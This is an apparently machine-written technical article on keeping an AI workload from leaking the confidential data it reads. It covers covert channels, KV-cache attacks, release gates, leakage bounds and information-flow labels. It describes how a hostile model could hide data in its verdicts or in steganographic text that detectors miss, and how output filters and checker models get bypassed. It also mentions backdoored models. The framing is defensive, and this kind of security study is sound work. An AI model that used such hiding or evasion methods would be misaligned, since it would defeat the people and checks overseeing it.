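# Keeping an AI workload's results from leaving: access control, memory isolation, capabilities and secure processors compared with cryptography

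## Why it is hard to stop a program from passing on what it reads

In computer security, confinement means preventing a program from passing what it has read to anyone except the authorised recipient. The problem goes back to the shared computers of the early 1970s. It matters again for AI because many of the jobs people want to give AI models involve data that its owners will not hand over, such as medical notes, source code or lists of suspect bank accounts. Engineers have tried to solve it with access rules in operating systems, protected memory, specially built processors and cryptography, but each of these blocks only some of the ways data can leak.

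Suppose an outside inspector must check each week whether a company is keeping to a safety agreement, using the company's confidential records. The inspector supplies an AI model that reads the records on the company's machines. Only one of four verdicts may leave each week: compliant, minor breach, serious breach, or unable to tell. The company distrusts the model because strangers trained it and it will read all the records. Whoever runs the machines could change the verdict before it leaves, or copy the model, learn what it looks for and alter the records to pass, so the inspector distrusts the machines.

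The workload is the AI program in this story, including its model, its code and any tools it runs. The release limit is the rule for what may leave, to whom, how often and in what form. Here, it allows one of four possible verdicts to go to the inspector each week. The release gate is the only component permitted to pass results out, and it checks each result against the release limit. The host is everything around the protected area in which the workload runs: the operating system, the hypervisor (software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) and the people who operate them.

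The company is invented, but researchers have proposed similar arrangements. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe a regulator whose model reads a business's code and database to check whether it mishandles personal data. The model can output only YES or NO. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes something similar for safety tests where the model's developer and the auditor do not trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has already run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with the AI developer Anthropic and the privacy-software group OpenMined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that AI systems that work on sensitive data and output only a harmless result were one to four years away, and warned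 that people may not be able to trust a model capable enough for the job.

### Permission to read

The company's usual tool is access control. A list states which users and programs may open a file, and the operating system checks the list whenever one of them tries. In the inspector case, the list must allow the model to open the records, since it cannot judge them otherwise, but the list does not control what the model does with them afterward. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, describe the problem as circular. To protect a secret with read permissions alone, the owner must grant them only to programs that will not leak it, and the permissions cannot be used to identify those programs.

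*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar point. Under discretionary access control, the usual kind, anyone with access to information may pass it on. Mandatory access control is stricter because the system's policy sets rules that neither programs nor file owners can relax, and those rules still apply after a program has read the information. This is much closer to what the company needs, but NIST adds that the policy applies only within the system's boundary.

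Encryption and firewalls do not stop a program from passing on what it reads. An encrypted line protects data only between its two ends. A firewall that lets the workload's verdict through also lets through whatever the workload has encoded in it.

### Lampson's list of leaks

The problem got its name from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), in which Butler Lampson imagined a customer who hands data to a service that somebody else wrote. The service can harm the customer by doing the job badly or by leaking the data to the service's owner. If the job is done badly, the customer can produce the wrong outputs as evidence in a dispute, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson therefore required that any program, once confined, be unable to leak, even if a misbehaving one gets stuck as a result.

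Here the company is the customer, the workload is the service and the inspector is the service's owner. One important difference is that the inspector is entitled to the verdict, whereas Lampson's service owner was supposed to learn nothing about the customer's data.

Most of the leaks that Lampson listed are straightforward. A service with its own memory can keep what a customer gives it and hand it over the next time its owner calls the service. It can write a permanent file in the owner's directory, or make a temporary file and let the owner read it before it disappears. It can send the owner a message through the operating system. It can also encode information in the customer's bill by varying the charges, because the owner has to see a copy. A strict format for bills reduces this leak to between a few bits and a few tens of bits. If the owner pays for the computing time, the service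 can also encode information in the amount of time it uses, but making the customer pay prevents this.

A workload can also leak data through file locks. Some systems will not let one program write a file while another is reading it, so a program that tries to open a busy file gets an error. The workload and an accomplice program can use these errors to pass bits by agreeing on three files, which Lampson called data, sendclock and receiveclock. The workload opens data to send a 1 or leaves it closed to send a 0, then opens sendclock to show that the bit is ready. The accomplice repeatedly tries to open sendclock. When it gets an error, it tries data, notes whether that also fails, and opens receiveclock to confirm receipt. The workload detects this and closes sendclock, the accomplice closes receiveclock, and the next bit can be sent. The workload does all this without writing to a file or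 sending a message, by opening and closing files it is allowed to read.

The last leak needs no shared file, because a program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while another program on the same machine measures the effect on its own speed. The signal is noisy and may be very slow, but codes from information theory can get a message through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

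### Isolation, transitivity, masking

Lampson's first requirement is that a confined program keep nothing from one call to the next. Shumailov and colleagues ask the same of an AI model and call it statelessness. This gives limited protection in the inspector case because the same records are still there the following week. A workload that can find out the date can use it to choose which piece of a document to send next, without remembering what it sent before.

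A memoryless program is confined if it makes no calls on any other program, a rule known as total isolation. The lock trick shows why "call" must cover every transfer of control that the program causes, including requests to the supervisor (the core of the operating system). The rule is useless in practice because, as Crowell, Ng and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Confinement Problem*, a process in total isolation cannot output a result.

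The workable version of confinement is transitivity, which lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or it is also confined. Nobody can confine the supervisor, so the customer has to trust it, and Lampson acknowledged that a trustworthy supervisor is hard to write. Its designers have to list every path by which data could escape and block each one, and there is probably no rigorous way to be sure the list is complete.

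The third rule, masking, deals with the bill and the system load. The caller must determine everything that the confined program feeds into such channels, and the supervisor must make the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or generating fake disk traffic. Letting customers write their own bills sounds absurd, but Lampson compared it to a purchase order: the customer works out the price from the vendor's published terms, and the vendor can refuse the job. Where full masking costs too much, a customer who can live with some leakage may settle for a bound on its rate. (Steven Lipner's reply, which Crowell and colleagues summarise, was that timing is very hard to mask on a machine that people share.)

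Masking works for nearly everything in the inspector case. The company can fix how long each run lasts, what the invoice shows and when the verdict goes out. It cannot mask the verdict itself, because a company that determined the verdict would be inspecting itself. The verdict therefore has to pass from a program the company distrusts to a reader it also distrusts, and the only remedy is to limit how much information the verdict can carry. The limit is at most two bits a week if there really are only four possible messages and a fixed time for sending them.

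### Channels

Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel through which a program can pass on information. A storage channel is something the supervisor maintains that the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read. Files and messages are storage channels, and Lampson also counted locks. A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to have, such as the bill or the verdict. A covert channel is something never intended to carry information, such as the load on the system.

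Later writers drew the categories differently. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, called a channel covert if a process can exploit it to transfer information against the security policy, and divided such channels into storage and timing channels. That division is disputed, since many real channels have features of both. The sender's intent is a more useful test. A covert channel is now commonly defined as a path by which a program deliberately sends information through something not meant for communication, and the lock trick fits that definition.

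A side channel is a path by which a program leaks information unintentionally, through observable effects of running. If the leak is deliberate, the path is called a covert channel. Crowell and colleagues give an example of each. In the 1990s Paul Kocher showed that an observer can work out secrets that software is handling by timing its cryptographic operations. The Keyboard JitterBug is a keystroke logger that slightly delays key presses so that someone watching the network traffic can read a message from the timing. Careful programming can shrink a side channel, but it cannot be relied on against a covert channel, because the programmer may be the attacker.

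### The part that has to work

Transitivity still leaves some components that nobody can confine and everybody relies on. The Department of Defense named these the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a policy to hold. Here the policy is the release limit, which holds even if everything outside the base is faulty or malicious. The two sides in the inspector case would disagree about what belongs in the base, because the company may be happy to rely on its own operating system and the inspector is not. A design that satisfies both has to keep the inspector's model and the company's operating system out of the base, which pushes designers towards special hardware and cryptography.

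The component that does the checking is the reference monitor. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described it as a check on every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program, against a list of authorised uses. It has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it. If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security machinery and must meet the same standard.
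- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works in all cases.

Anderson compared a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, with this standard. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own region of memory, which is a reference monitor of a kind. But most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while acting for a user. The operating system itself could not count as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Several teams hired to break in had succeeded.

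Even a perfect reference monitor would not solve Lampson's problem, because every file opening in the lock trick is an access that the monitor would rightly approve.

### Who may be hostile

| Party | In the inspector case | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Workload author | The inspector, or whoever trained the model or hid instructions in it | Everything the workload reads, and every effect it can cause |
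| Host operator | The company's administrators | Operating system, hypervisor, disks, ordinary memory, the power to stop and restart |
| Recipient | The inspector's office | The verdicts, their timing, the choice of what to ask next |
| Other users of the machine | Any program or customer sharing the hardware | Shared caches, and changes in speed |
| Someone with physical access | A technician or a thief | Memory chips, wiring, power consumption |

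A program's author and the recipient of what it leaks can work together. In Lampson's problem they are the same person, as they are here. Two parties who would never cooperate can also be hostile to each other, as an inspector and the inspected normally are.

Published work differs in which attackers it considers. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) assumes that the server's software is untrusted and that participants may send malicious queries, but it trusts the chip's manufacturer and excludes side channels. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) treats the company that runs the AI service as the attacker. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) assumes that the operating system and hardware behave correctly, and studies attacks by other programs, network clients and suppliers of malicious model files.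 Anderson assumed physical security. A claim that a system "keeps data confidential" therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacker its designers had in mind and what that attacker could see.

### Where the secrets sit while a model runs

Running a language model for users is called "serving". As *Oneiros* (2025) describes it, the software first copies the weights, the numbers that training produced, from the computer's main memory into the memory of an accelerator, usually a graphics processor. It then sends the prompt, which contains the instructions and the text to be read, as tokens (words or pieces of words). The accelerator processes the whole prompt and then produces the answer token by token. To avoid repeating work, it stores some intermediate results for every token so far, in two sets of vectors called keys and values. This KV cache grows with the length of the text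 and can reach gigabytes. In the inspector case, the weights and the instructions are the inspector's secrets, and the rest of the prompt and most of the cache contain the company's secrets.

Anyone who has the cache and the model's weights can often turn the cache back into text, even though it looks like meaningless numbers. Luo and colleagues do so by running candidate tokens through their own copy of the model, one position at a time, and keeping the token whose keys and values match those in the cache. The review *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) mentions an attack that recovered almost all of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3. Plain copies of the prompt can also be exposed, even when a company runs the model on its own machines. On ordinary personal computers, Ibrahim and colleagues found that prompts were still readable in memory after the model had answered, and that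 some desktop applications also wrote them to disk. In the serving program llama.cpp, one logged-in client could restore another's saved conversation in all 200 attempts.

When several customers share a serving system, they often share the cache too. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that the software looks up entries by their text alone, so a prompt that begins the same way as another customer's recent prompt needs less work and gets a faster reply. Ibrahim and colleagues timed replies across a real long-distance network and could tell cached openings from new ones perfectly for all four models they tried. Luo and colleagues doubt that an outsider can use this to read a stranger's prompt, since a common design stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens and a guess has to get a whole block right. Their objection is fair for unpredictable text, but less so for a standard form with one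 blank to fill in. It doesn't apply to a covert channel, because a workload that can submit prompts to the shared system can agree on an opening with an accomplice in advance, so neither has to guess. The workload signals a 1 by submitting that opening and a 0 by not submitting it, and the accomplice then submits the same opening and times the reply.

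## Deciding what may leave and building the gate that releases it

If the company has closed every covert channel, so that only the verdict leaves the machine, a hostile workload can still leak data through the verdict itself, and further isolation cannot prevent this. The workload could assign the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the four verdicts, and each week report whichever one matches the next two bits of a stolen password. The release gate would let the verdict through because both the answer and the recipient are permitted. The two sides therefore have to agree on how much information an answer can carry, and write that into the release limit, before the workload reads anything.

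### Writing the release limit

Shumailov and colleagues propose a design in which the parties agree in advance on a model, a prompt, and constraints on inputs and outputs. Their simplest example is the "millionaires' problem", in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Each input must be a 32-bit whole number, and the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second". The inspector and the company must agree on more, because their arrangement runs for years and somebody may be monitoring the connection.

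| Term | What the two sides agree | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The inspector's office, which alone can decrypt the verdict | Several recipients can pool different answers |
| Format | One of four codes | Spare room in the answer can hold a hidden message |
| Size | Every message has the same length | "Compliant" is shorter than "serious breach", so an eavesdropper can tell them apart even under encryption |
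| Frequency | One verdict, every Monday at nine | Extra verdicts carry extra information, and so does the time of release |
| Purpose | One fixed question, put to one fixed model | The inspector can ask about matters outside the agreement |
| Failure | The gate sends "unable to tell" | Silence becomes a fifth message |

Purpose is the hardest term to enforce, because a gate cannot check why someone wants an answer. The nearest substitute is to keep the prompt fixed. If the inspector could rewrite it every week, even an honest workload would leak, because a new prompt could define "serious breach" as a particular bank being on the customer list.

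The gate should run independently of the workload and send "unable to tell" whenever the workload crashes, runs out of time or produces something that isn't a verdict. If the gate sent nothing, a hostile workload could fail on purpose and use the silence as a signal. The company may also want failures, because "unable to tell" is better for it than "serious breach". The agreement should therefore specify how many consecutive weeks of "unable to tell" entitle the inspector to come and look in person.

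### How much a verdict can carry

A choice among N possible answers carries at most log₂ N bits. One verdict a week, chosen from four, therefore carries at most two bits, and a hostile workload could leak a 128-bit encryption key in 64 weeks. If the gate sometimes stays silent, "no answer" is a fifth outcome, which raises the limit to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits a week, and shortens the leak to 56 weeks. The limit holds however capable the workload is, and it doesn't depend on anyone detecting anything.

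A limit of two bits a week protects bulk data very well, since copying a gigabyte of records at that rate would take about 77 million years. It is much weaker protection for short secrets such as keys, which can unlock a great deal. The company can therefore keep keys and passwords out of the records, or change them more than once a year.

A workload that leaks at the full rate also has to give false verdicts. If the stolen bits look random, three verdicts in four will be something other than "compliant", and a company with a clean record will protest if it can see them. A workload could be harder to detect if it sent at most one false "unable to tell" a year and encoded the message in the choice of week. The 52 possible weeks, plus the option of sending none, give 5.7 bits a year, so leaking the key would take more than 22 years. But if companies can see their verdicts, a dishonest one can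 learn which alterations to its records get past the model.

### How much a paragraph can carry

Suppose the inspector asks for a written explanation of 500 tokens. Language models typically choose each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, according to *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025), so each token can carry up to 16.6 bits and the whole explanation up to about 8,300 bits. That figure counts every possible sequence of tokens, but most of them are gibberish, which the company would notice. The figure for natural-looking text is therefore more useful.

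Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured how predictable human writing is by running 925 Reddit stories through a language model. The stories averaged 2.56 nats (about 3.7 bits) per token, or roughly 1,850 bits in 500 tokens. Text written by models is more predictable, which leaves less room for a hidden message. Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, hid messages in the replies of three models with about seven billion parameters each, at rates of 0.67 to 1.6 bits per token. A 500-token reply could therefore hold between 340 and 800 bits, enough for two to six 128-bit keys.

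Steganography hides a message inside something that looks innocent. Language models suit it because they pick each token partly at random from a range of likely ones, and the hidden message can determine those picks instead. The recipient needs the same model and a shared secret key to read the message. Pang and Bai prove that nobody without the key can tell such text from the model's ordinary output in any reasonable amount of computing time. A detector they trained on examples did about as well as guessing. The inspector, who supplied the model and perhaps the code that runs it, would have everything needed to use this method.

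### Min-entropy leakage

Counting the possible answers gives a ceiling, but it does not say what a leak does for an attacker. Min-entropy leakage does, by measuring how much easier the secret becomes to guess. Call the secret X and the released answer Y. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022) defines the min-entropy of X from the probability of its likeliest value:

$$H_\infty(X) = -\log_2 \max_x p(x)$$

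After seeing the answer, the attacker guesses whichever value is now likeliest. Averaging the chance of success over all the answers gives

$$H_\infty(X \mid Y) = -\log_2 \sum_y p(y)\,\max_x p(x \mid y)$$

The leakage is the first quantity minus the second. A leak of k bits multiplies the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try by 2ᵏ. If the secret is which of ten equally likely banks the company works with, one two-bit verdict can raise that chance from one in ten to four in ten.

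The more familiar measure, Shannon's, averages the information leaked and can be badly misleading here. A workload that reveals an entire 128-bit key one time in eight, and nothing otherwise, leaks 16 bits by Shannon's measure. That suggests 112 bits of protection remain, but the attacker has a one-in-eight chance of getting the key. The min-entropy leakage is 125 bits, which leaves 3 bits of protection and so matches the attacker's actual chance.

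To find the worst case, write C(x, y) for the probability that secret x produces answer y. For each answer, take the largest probability that any secret gives it, and add these up:

$$\text{capacity} = \sum_y \max_x C(x, y)$$

*Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) explains that this sum limits the factor by which an attacker's expected gain can grow, whatever the attacker knew beforehand and is trying to achieve. No term can exceed 1, so with N possible answers the sum is at most N and the leakage is at most log₂ N bits. This is the same limit as the counting rule, now expressed as how much an attacker's guessing can improve. The measure does not show which facts leak. If a workload reports "serious breach" only when a particular person appears in the records, it stays within two bits, but an inspector who sees that report can be certain the person is there.

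### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee about exactly that kind of leak. A mechanism M satisfies it, with parameter ε, if for every possible answer y

$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') = y]$$

In the usual version, x and x′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's data. When ε is small, each answer is almost as likely with that person's data as without it. The workload in the last example breaks the rule for every value of ε, since "serious breach" would have zero probability without that person. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) proves that differential privacy implies low leakage and that the converse is false.

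The guarantee requires randomness, and the gate has to add it, because a hostile workload would leave it out. Gonze and colleagues study a stricter, "local" version in which x and x′ can be any two inputs. One of the mechanisms they analyse, generalised randomised response, is easy to apply to verdicts. The gate usually passes on the workload's verdict but sometimes replaces it with one of the other three, picked at random. Using the capacity formula above, the leakage is at most

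$$\log_2 \frac{4e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + 3}$$

With ε = 1, the gate can leak 0.93 bits instead of 2, but it passes on the workload's verdict only 48% of the time, which makes the inspection useless. With ε = 3, it passes on the verdict 87% of the time but can leak 1.8 bits, so the company has gained little. Noise works much better for statistics about large groups, where the errors average out. Google and Apple use the local version to collect usage figures from browsers and phones.

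In the usual version of differential privacy, even a small ε hides only one person's contribution, so it does little to protect a secret that appears in thousands of records, such as how the company sets its prices. *Differential Privacy* (2011) gives a limit on total leakage that depends on both ε and the number of people in the data, and shows that some mechanisms reach it. Repeated releases weaken the protection because their ε values add up. Gonze and colleagues note that two mechanisms with the same ε can differ a good deal in how often an attacker guesses a person's true value, since ε describes only the worst case.

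### Building the gate

With only four possible verdicts, the gate can be a very short program. It reads one code from the workload, replaces anything unexpected with "unable to tell", encrypts the result at a fixed length, waits until nine on Monday and sends it. People can read and test all of this, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. The verdict comes from secret records, so a strict rule would keep it secret too, and only the gate has the authority to make an exception. Security engineers call this declassification, and operating systems that label data have rules for who may do it.

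Loose formats are easy to write by accident. Shumailov and colleagues describe two companies that want to know how many of five customer age groups they have in common. The answer is a whole number from 0 to 5, which carries at most 2.6 bits, but the constraint the researchers suggest allows any "float", a decimal number that usually takes 32 bits. A hostile model could put a message in the digits after the decimal point. The order of a list can also carry a message, up to 4.6 bits for four items, unless the gate sorts them.

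The gate needs a separate rule for message size, even when the recipient is allowed to read everything. If a reply can have any length from 1 to 500 tokens, an eavesdropper who cannot decrypt it can still learn up to nine bits from its length. To prevent this, the gate can pad every message to the maximum length. Ryoan, a system for confining untrusted programs on secure processors, offers partial protection by making output size depend only on input size.

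A query budget limits the total information released over time. For fixed verdicts, a counter is enough. For free text, Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, gives each destination an allowance of bits that refills at a set rate. The gate deducts the number of bits each message might be hiding, up to six per character for text that looks like encoded data. Once the allowance runs out, the gate delays or blocks suspicious messages. If recipients might cooperate, the limit should cover all of them together instead of each one separately.

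The gate has to record how much of the budget is left. The workload should keep no data between requests, as Lampson required, although clearing its memory does not lower the two-bit ceiling and can be awkward on accelerators. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that the Nvidia H100 and H200 had no mechanism for guaranteeing that memory was cleared, so operators had to resort to measures such as switching the power off and on.

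Human review is worth having for free text because a reviewer can stop a reply that plainly names a customer. But a reviewer cannot see zero-width characters, tell a Cyrillic "o" from a Latin one, or detect a message hidden by Pang and Bai's method. In the inspector case, it also matters whom the reviewer works for, because a company reviewer who can withhold verdicts can block a verdict of "serious breach".

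### Why filters give no bound

A content filter searches outgoing text for things that should not be there. It can stop a known secret or a known way of hiding one, but finding nothing does not limit what else the text may contain.

Metere's gate passes text through ten stages, which among other things strip out invisible characters, standardise spacing and replace synonyms with a single agreed word. Metere tested it and companion filters for images and sound against fifteen working programs that hide messages. With every text stage switched on, no messages from the text-hiding programs got through. With the default settings, messages hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms or encoded blocks all got through intact. The gate flagged every one of them but was set only to log them, to avoid disrupting legitimate traffic.

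The zeros apply only to the methods tested, and an attacker may need to change very little to get around the gate. In Metere's image tests, rounding each colour value to 128 levels wiped out messages hidden in the lowest bit, but an attacker who moved one bit up recovered everything. Rounding to 64 levels stopped both methods, though Metere acknowledges that moving up one more bit would defeat that as well. Some channels cannot be closed without ruining the product. Metere's gate limits an image's average brightness to eight levels, which still lets three bits through per image, and Metere reports this as a limit.

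A filter might look for the extra information itself. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, proves that rewriting a text to hide a message, while keeping the text's meaning, must increase its Kolmogorov complexity by roughly the complexity of the message. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the text. No program can calculate it in general, so Shportko used a score based on how well language models predict the text. Over 300 samples, the scores with and without hidden messages differed clearly on average, but this doesn't show that the score can reliably detect a single message. Pang and Bai's method also avoids any comparison between an original text and a rewritten one, because it rewrites nothing. It substitutes the hidden message for random choices that an ordinary reply would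 contain anyway.

A second model can also rewrite every message in its own words, which should destroy anything hidden in the original wording. Metere includes this as an option but did not measure it. A rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps anything the workload encoded in the meaning, such as which of several true findings the message mentions. The message may also contain instructions aimed at the rewriter. An error in most of Metere's active stages blocks the message, but if the rewriting model fails, the message goes through unchanged.

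### A second model as checker

A second model can also decide whether a message may leave. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies AI assistants that look after somebody's private data while dealing with outsiders. In one of the paper's attacks, the outsider shares a page that mixes true and false statements about a person's health and asks the assistant to tidy it up. The assistant deletes the false statements, which reveals the true ones without it writing anything a filter could catch. This attack exposed 75.6% of the sensitive items when the defence relied on careful instructions to the assistant.

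Their own defence, FlowSeal, makes the decision outside the assistant. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing action and, when the recipient is unknown, calls a separate checking model. That model receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and returns "safe" or "blocked" without a reason. Leakage in the tidying attack fell to 2.3%. In another attack, which disguised the request as work on a shared document, leakage fell from 52.2% to 0.5%, and the assistant still completed 72.4% of its legitimate tasks. When the researchers removed the checking model and blocked every action it would have judged, leakage was still 1.3% and the assistant completed no tasks. When they allowed all those actions, the assistant completed 79.4% of tasks, but leakage rose to 24.9%.

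These results are good for the case Shim and colleagues set out to handle, an honest assistant that outsiders are trying to fool. They found that the checker can miss paraphrased secrets, and they expect it to struggle with a secret split across several harmless-looking messages. A hostile workload is a worse problem, because it could agree with the recipient on a code that the checker cannot recognise. FlowSeal's rule would not suit the inspector either, because it blocks anything derived from a protected record, including every honest verdict. Where free text is unavoidable, a checker is a sensible way to reduce accidental leaks, but the bit budget should be set as if the checker were not there.

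### A model as the trusted third party

The checker is one example of using a model in place of a person whom both sides trust to see everything and announce only the answer. Shumailov and colleagues call their version a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Cryptography can replace the trusted person for a small, well-defined calculation, but its overhead grows with the calculation, and nobody can write "does this business mishandle personal data?" as an exact formula. A model can attempt that question using only the computation needed to run it, but the parties must then rely on the model and its surroundings instead of mathematical proof. The model must keep no memory, information must flow only along routes that the parties have fixed and can verify, and the model must be both trustworthy and good enough for the task. In 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered all of these only partly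 achievable.

Even a malicious model can leak only two bits a week through a narrow gate, so the company hardly needs to trust it with secrets. Both sides still have to trust it to reach the right verdict, because the gate cannot distinguish a wrong verdict from a right one.

In a small test, Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini-1.5-Flash a thousand random graphs, each with a proposed colouring, and asked it to check that no two connected points had the same colour. It was right 35% of the time and recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. Models have improved enormously since then, so these results are a poor guide to current ones. A more lasting finding is that the model more often succeeded at writing a correct program to do the check. Both parties can read and test a program before either hands over any data, so it makes sense to use one for every part of an inspection that has exact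 rules and leave only the rest to the model's judgement.

A model's honesty is harder to establish than its competence. The proposal assumes that somebody has already vetted the model and found no backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). In the inspector case, the two sides don't trust each other on this point. The company would like to examine the model, in case it will report a breach whenever the inspector wants one. But a company with its own copy could work out how to alter its records to pass. Shumailov and colleagues recognise that the need to check everything that runs favours an open model, but that an open model also makes such attacks easier to prepare. Having a neutral party examine the model would help, but then the two sides would need a trusted third party after all.

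Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, make use of another ability that software has and people lack, which is forgetting on command. Selling an invention poses a well-known problem, because buyers want to see it before paying but no longer need to pay once they have seen it. Schlegel and Sun propose sending an AI agent to look instead. The agent would run on a secure processor, which isolates it from the machine's owner and can prove what software it started with, and it would delete everything it had learned if the buyer declined. This would help enforce the purpose term of a release limit, because deleted information cannot be put to another use.

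Their argument is game-theoretic, and they did not build or test a system. In one example, a shop sells to the same customer on two days. If the shop remembers the customer, buying on the first day raises the price on the second, so the customer holds back. In their model, the shop earns 0.45 on average if it remembers and 0.5 if it provably forgets. The result holds only if the shop forgets completely, which in practice means that the processor does not leak its secrets and no copy survives elsewhere.

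Deleting an agent's memory also doesn't take back an answer it has already sent. If an agent inspects an invention, reports "don't buy" and then forgets what it saw, the buyer still has the report. If the seller doesn't limit visits, the buyer could send a new agent every day with a different question and eventually work out the invention from the answers, without paying for it.

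## Enforcing the limit with operating-system labels

A release gate is useful only if the workload cannot bypass it. On a single machine, the oldest way to ensure this is mandatory access control. The operating system gives every process (a running program) and every file a label, and compares their labels whenever a process tries to read or write a file.

### No reading up, no writing down

The best-known rules belong to a model that Bell and LaPadula began to set out in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). The usual example has four levels: unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Each file has a level. Each process has a clearance, which is the highest level it may ever read, and a current level, which may be lower. Lecture notes from Purdue University give the rules as two comparisons:

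- **No reading up.** A process may read a file only if its current level is at least as high as the file's.
- **No writing down.** A process may write to a file only if its current level is no higher than the file's.

The ban on writing to a lower classification level stops even a trustworthy officer from writing an unclassified memo while working on top-secret files, because the text editor might secretly copy everything it opens. In the model, programs that have to move information downward as part of their job count as trusted and are exempt from the ban.

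A single ranking of levels doesn't suit the inspector case, where both sides have secrets and neither outranks the other. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out the general rules that labels should follow. A → B means that information labelled A may flow to something labelled B. Every label may flow to itself. If A → B and B → C, then A → C, since otherwise the rules would forbid in one step what they allow in two. Flow can't be allowed in both directions between two different labels, because one of them would then be redundant. There is a lowest label, which suits public data. Any two labels A and B also have a join, written A ⊕ B, which is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. Anything a program computes from A and B receives this label. A finite set of labels with these properties is a lattice.

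In one useful kind of lattice, each label is a set of categories. Denning's example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Anything computed from a {medical} file and a {financial} file is labelled {medical, financial}, and may flow only to places whose labels include both categories. A process labelled p that reads a₁ to aₘ and writes to b₁ to bₙ is safe if

$$a_1 \oplus \dots \oplus a_m \;\to\; p \;\to\; b_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

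The label covers everything the process writes, whichever line of code writes it. This matters because a program can leak information by not writing. Suppose b starts at 1 and a program runs "if a = 0 then set b to 0". If b is still 1 afterward, anyone who reads it knows that a is not 0, even though the program never copied a anywhere. Denning called this an implicit flow. If the whole process carries a's label, it cannot write to a less restricted b, whether or not a is 0.

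### The inspector's model gets a label

The company puts its records in the category "company", and the inspector puts the model's weights and prompt in the category "inspector". The network's label is the empty set, so it may receive only data that belongs to neither category. A run then goes as follows:

1. The workload loads its weights and prompt, and its label becomes {inspector}.
2. It asks to read a record. Its clearance covers both categories, so the system raises its label to the join, {company, inspector}, and allows the read.
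3. It tries to send something over the network. The network's label lacks both categories, so the system refuses.
4. It tries to leave the data in a temporary file instead. That file must carry both categories too, and any program that reads it takes on the same label and meets the same refusal.
5. It passes a verdict to the release gate, which has the right to remove both categories. The gate checks that the verdict is one of the four permitted codes and sends it.

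Denning pointed out that a program could leak a number by deliberately breaking the rules that many times, because its owner could then count the refused operations in the log. The company therefore has to give the log the same label as the records.

Rising labels can also leak information if the system applies them to files. In an example that Denning takes from J. S. Fenton, files b and c start out public, and both contain "false". One process reads a secret yes-or-no answer and writes "true" into c only if the answer is no, which makes c secret. Another process then reads c and writes "true" into b only if c still contains "false". If the secret answer is yes, c is still public and "false", so the second process writes "true" into b, which stays public. If the answer is no, c contains "true", so b stays public and "false". Anyone can read the secret answer in b. A safer system fixes a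 file's label when a program creates the file, so it refuses the write to c.

### Noninterference

Bell and LaPadula's rules restrict reading and writing. Noninterference restricts what people can learn. Divide the users of a system into High, who handle secrets, and Low, who must not learn them. Let w be any sequence of inputs from both groups, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with High's inputs deleted. A deterministic system satisfies noninterference if, for every w,

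$$\text{out}_{\text{Low}}(w) = \text{out}_{\text{Low}}(\text{purge}(w))$$

In other words, Low sees exactly what it would have seen if High had done nothing at all.

Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* shows that a system can satisfy Bell and LaPadula's rules but violate noninterference, or the reverse. Suppose a High user creates a file called "agents", and a Low user then tries to create a file with the same name and fails. Bell and LaPadula's rules can be satisfied because Low has not read a High file, but noninterference is broken because Low has learned that the file exists. Now suppose a Low user can run a command that copies one High file into another. Bell and LaPadula's rules forbid this because Low may not read High files. Noninterference allows it because nothing that Low can see changes.

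Noninterference is closer to what people usually mean by "no leak", but it is often too strict to use. It forbids sending encrypted secrets over a public line, because the encrypted message depends on High's input even if nobody can decode it. It also forbids the inspector's weekly verdict, which has to depend on the records. Closing smaller leaks can also make a system unpleasant to use. To prevent the clash over "agents", a database can store several values in the same place under different labels. Denning worked on such a design in the 1980s and, in a speech quoted in the Purdue notes, recalled deciding that she would never want to use it.

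### SELinux, HiStar and Flume

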